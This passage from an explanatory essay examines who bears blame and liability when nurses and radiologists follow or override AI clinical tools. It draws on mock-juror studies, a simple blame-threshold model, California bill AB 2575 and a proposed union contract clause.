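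Vasquez deserved some blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had given her the monotonous task of watching a system that rarely needed her, and had done little to keep her attentive. Elish's idea explains what is wrong with blaming only Vasquez, without excusing her.

The opposing argument is that professionals must answer for their own judgment. If a nurse could always defend herself by pointing to a low score, she would have less reason to look at the patient. Nurses' unions argue that nurses should be able to overrule software because they know things it doesn't, so the unions can't also claim that a nurse has no responsibility for using that knowledge.

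Both arguments are right, and they are compatible if blame depends on how much control the worker had. If the man with internal bleeding was gray and sweating, and his nurse had time to examine him and could change his score, she should be held responsible for not doing so. But if he looked well, or she had eight patients and could not edit the score, most of the responsibility belongs to the hospital and the vendor.

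According to the hospitals' briefing, clinicians hold "full authority over care decisions and full accountability for treatment." A hospital that relies on this principle in court should have to show that the nurse really had that authority. That would be difficult if its protocol was to follow the score.

### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to the study's figures on the website of AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9 percent held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed when AI had found it, compared with 50 percent when AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that radiologists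 who miss something AI finds could be worse off than if they had used no AI.

When the researchers told participants that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. A worker who may have to defend an override therefore has good reason to want the tool's error rates on record.

How a clinician uses AI also matters. In a 2026 follow-up, which Penn State also describes, nearly 75 percent of mock jurors found that a radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when he read it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. AJMC (2026) reports that the study cannot predict what happens in real cases. A second reading takes time, so a hospital that wants this protection has to give its radiologists fewer scans.

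In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI recommends unusual treatment. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, with or without the AI's support. She was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

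| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 U.S. adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The American adults rated the doctor's choice of dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points higher when it was the standard dose. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. These physicians judged a nonstandard dose much more favorably when AI had recommended it. Some of the other differences in the German ratings could be due to chance.

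These differences are small, and every average was above the middle of the scale. Participants made their judgments in 2023 and 2024, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Even so, the studies consistently suggest that when a patient is harmed, a clinician who departed from the AI's recommendation can expect somewhat more blame than one who followed it.

Jurors also see only the overrides that ended badly. If a nurse rejects a wrong AI score and saves the patient, there is no injury to sue over. Jurors may therefore conclude that rejecting AI is more dangerous than it is.

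Courts have so far provided little evidence on this question. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. These are only allegations, so they do not yet show how judges will treat a clinician who followed or rejected an AI recommendation.

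### How blame changes what workers do

If following a wrong recommendation would hurt a patient as much as rejecting a right one, a nurse who thinks only of the patient should override the software whenever she believes it is more likely wrong than right. A nurse who also worries about her job will consider which mistake would get her into more trouble.

Let p be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Let O be the blame she expects for overriding a right recommendation, and F the blame for following a wrong one. She protects herself best by overriding only when

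p > O / (O + F)

If a worker expects four times as much blame for a wrong override as for following a wrong recommendation, she will override only when she is more than 80 percent sure that the software is wrong. If the reverse is true, she will override as soon as she is more than 20 percent sure, and so will reject many recommendations that she thinks are probably right.

Some clinicians already worry about being held responsible for overriding an AI tool or for trusting one. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, 3 of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool. A family doctor said he would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its mistakes. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist expected to be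 blamed for trusting a machine if a patient then died by suicide.

Paperwork can have a similar effect. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to record their reasons whether they accept or reject a tool's suggestion. Many employers would be tempted to require reasons only for overrides, which would make following the software quicker. A hospital could avoid this by asking for a one-line reason in either case, and only for important decisions.

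### Who should bear the loss?

One solution is to protect workers who make an honest choice, whether they follow the software or override it. An early version of AB 2575 declared that workers should not be penalized for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved. Amendments proposed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) removed that declaration, though the bill still banned employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding the technology or relying on it.

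If a nurse faces no punishment for an honest decision to follow or override the system, she can focus on what is best for the patient. The protection should apply only if she actually made a decision, so it would not cover a nurse who accepted every score without looking at any patients. But protecting the nurse does nothing for the patient, who still needs money for his care.

The other solution is to make the employer or vendor pay for the harm. A hospital, for example, chooses the software, can compare its scores with what happened to thousands of patients, and can buy insurance. The vendor is usually the only one who can correct a design fault. A nurse can do none of these things, so making her pay would do little to prevent future injuries.

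Making companies pay also has drawbacks. A vendor that fears lawsuits over missed cases may set its software to flag almost everyone, which would give nurses too many false alarms. The California Hospital Association and its allies warned that AB 2575's liability provisions would force hospitals to reconsider their use of beneficial tools. Some patients would be worse off if hospitals dropped a good sepsis alert. But a hospital that keeps a tool only because somebody else pays for the tool's mistakes has no good way to tell whether it is worth using.

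The two solutions work best together. The employer should compensate the patient and recover money from the vendor if the software was defective. It should not punish a worker for an honest decision. A union could ask for this clause:

> The Hospital shall not discipline a nurse for an honest clinical decision to follow or override software. The Hospital shall defend her against any claim arising from that decision, pay any damages, and not seek repayment from her.

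Hospitals might accept the second sentence more readily than the first, because they usually pay for their nurses' mistakes anyway. California law already requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

The hospital also needs to check its contract with the vendor. Baker Botts suggests that companies using another firm's AI should review the terms that decide who pays for a claim. If the hospital has agreed to cover the vendor's losses, it will pay for design faults that it cannot correct, and the vendor will have less reason to correct them.
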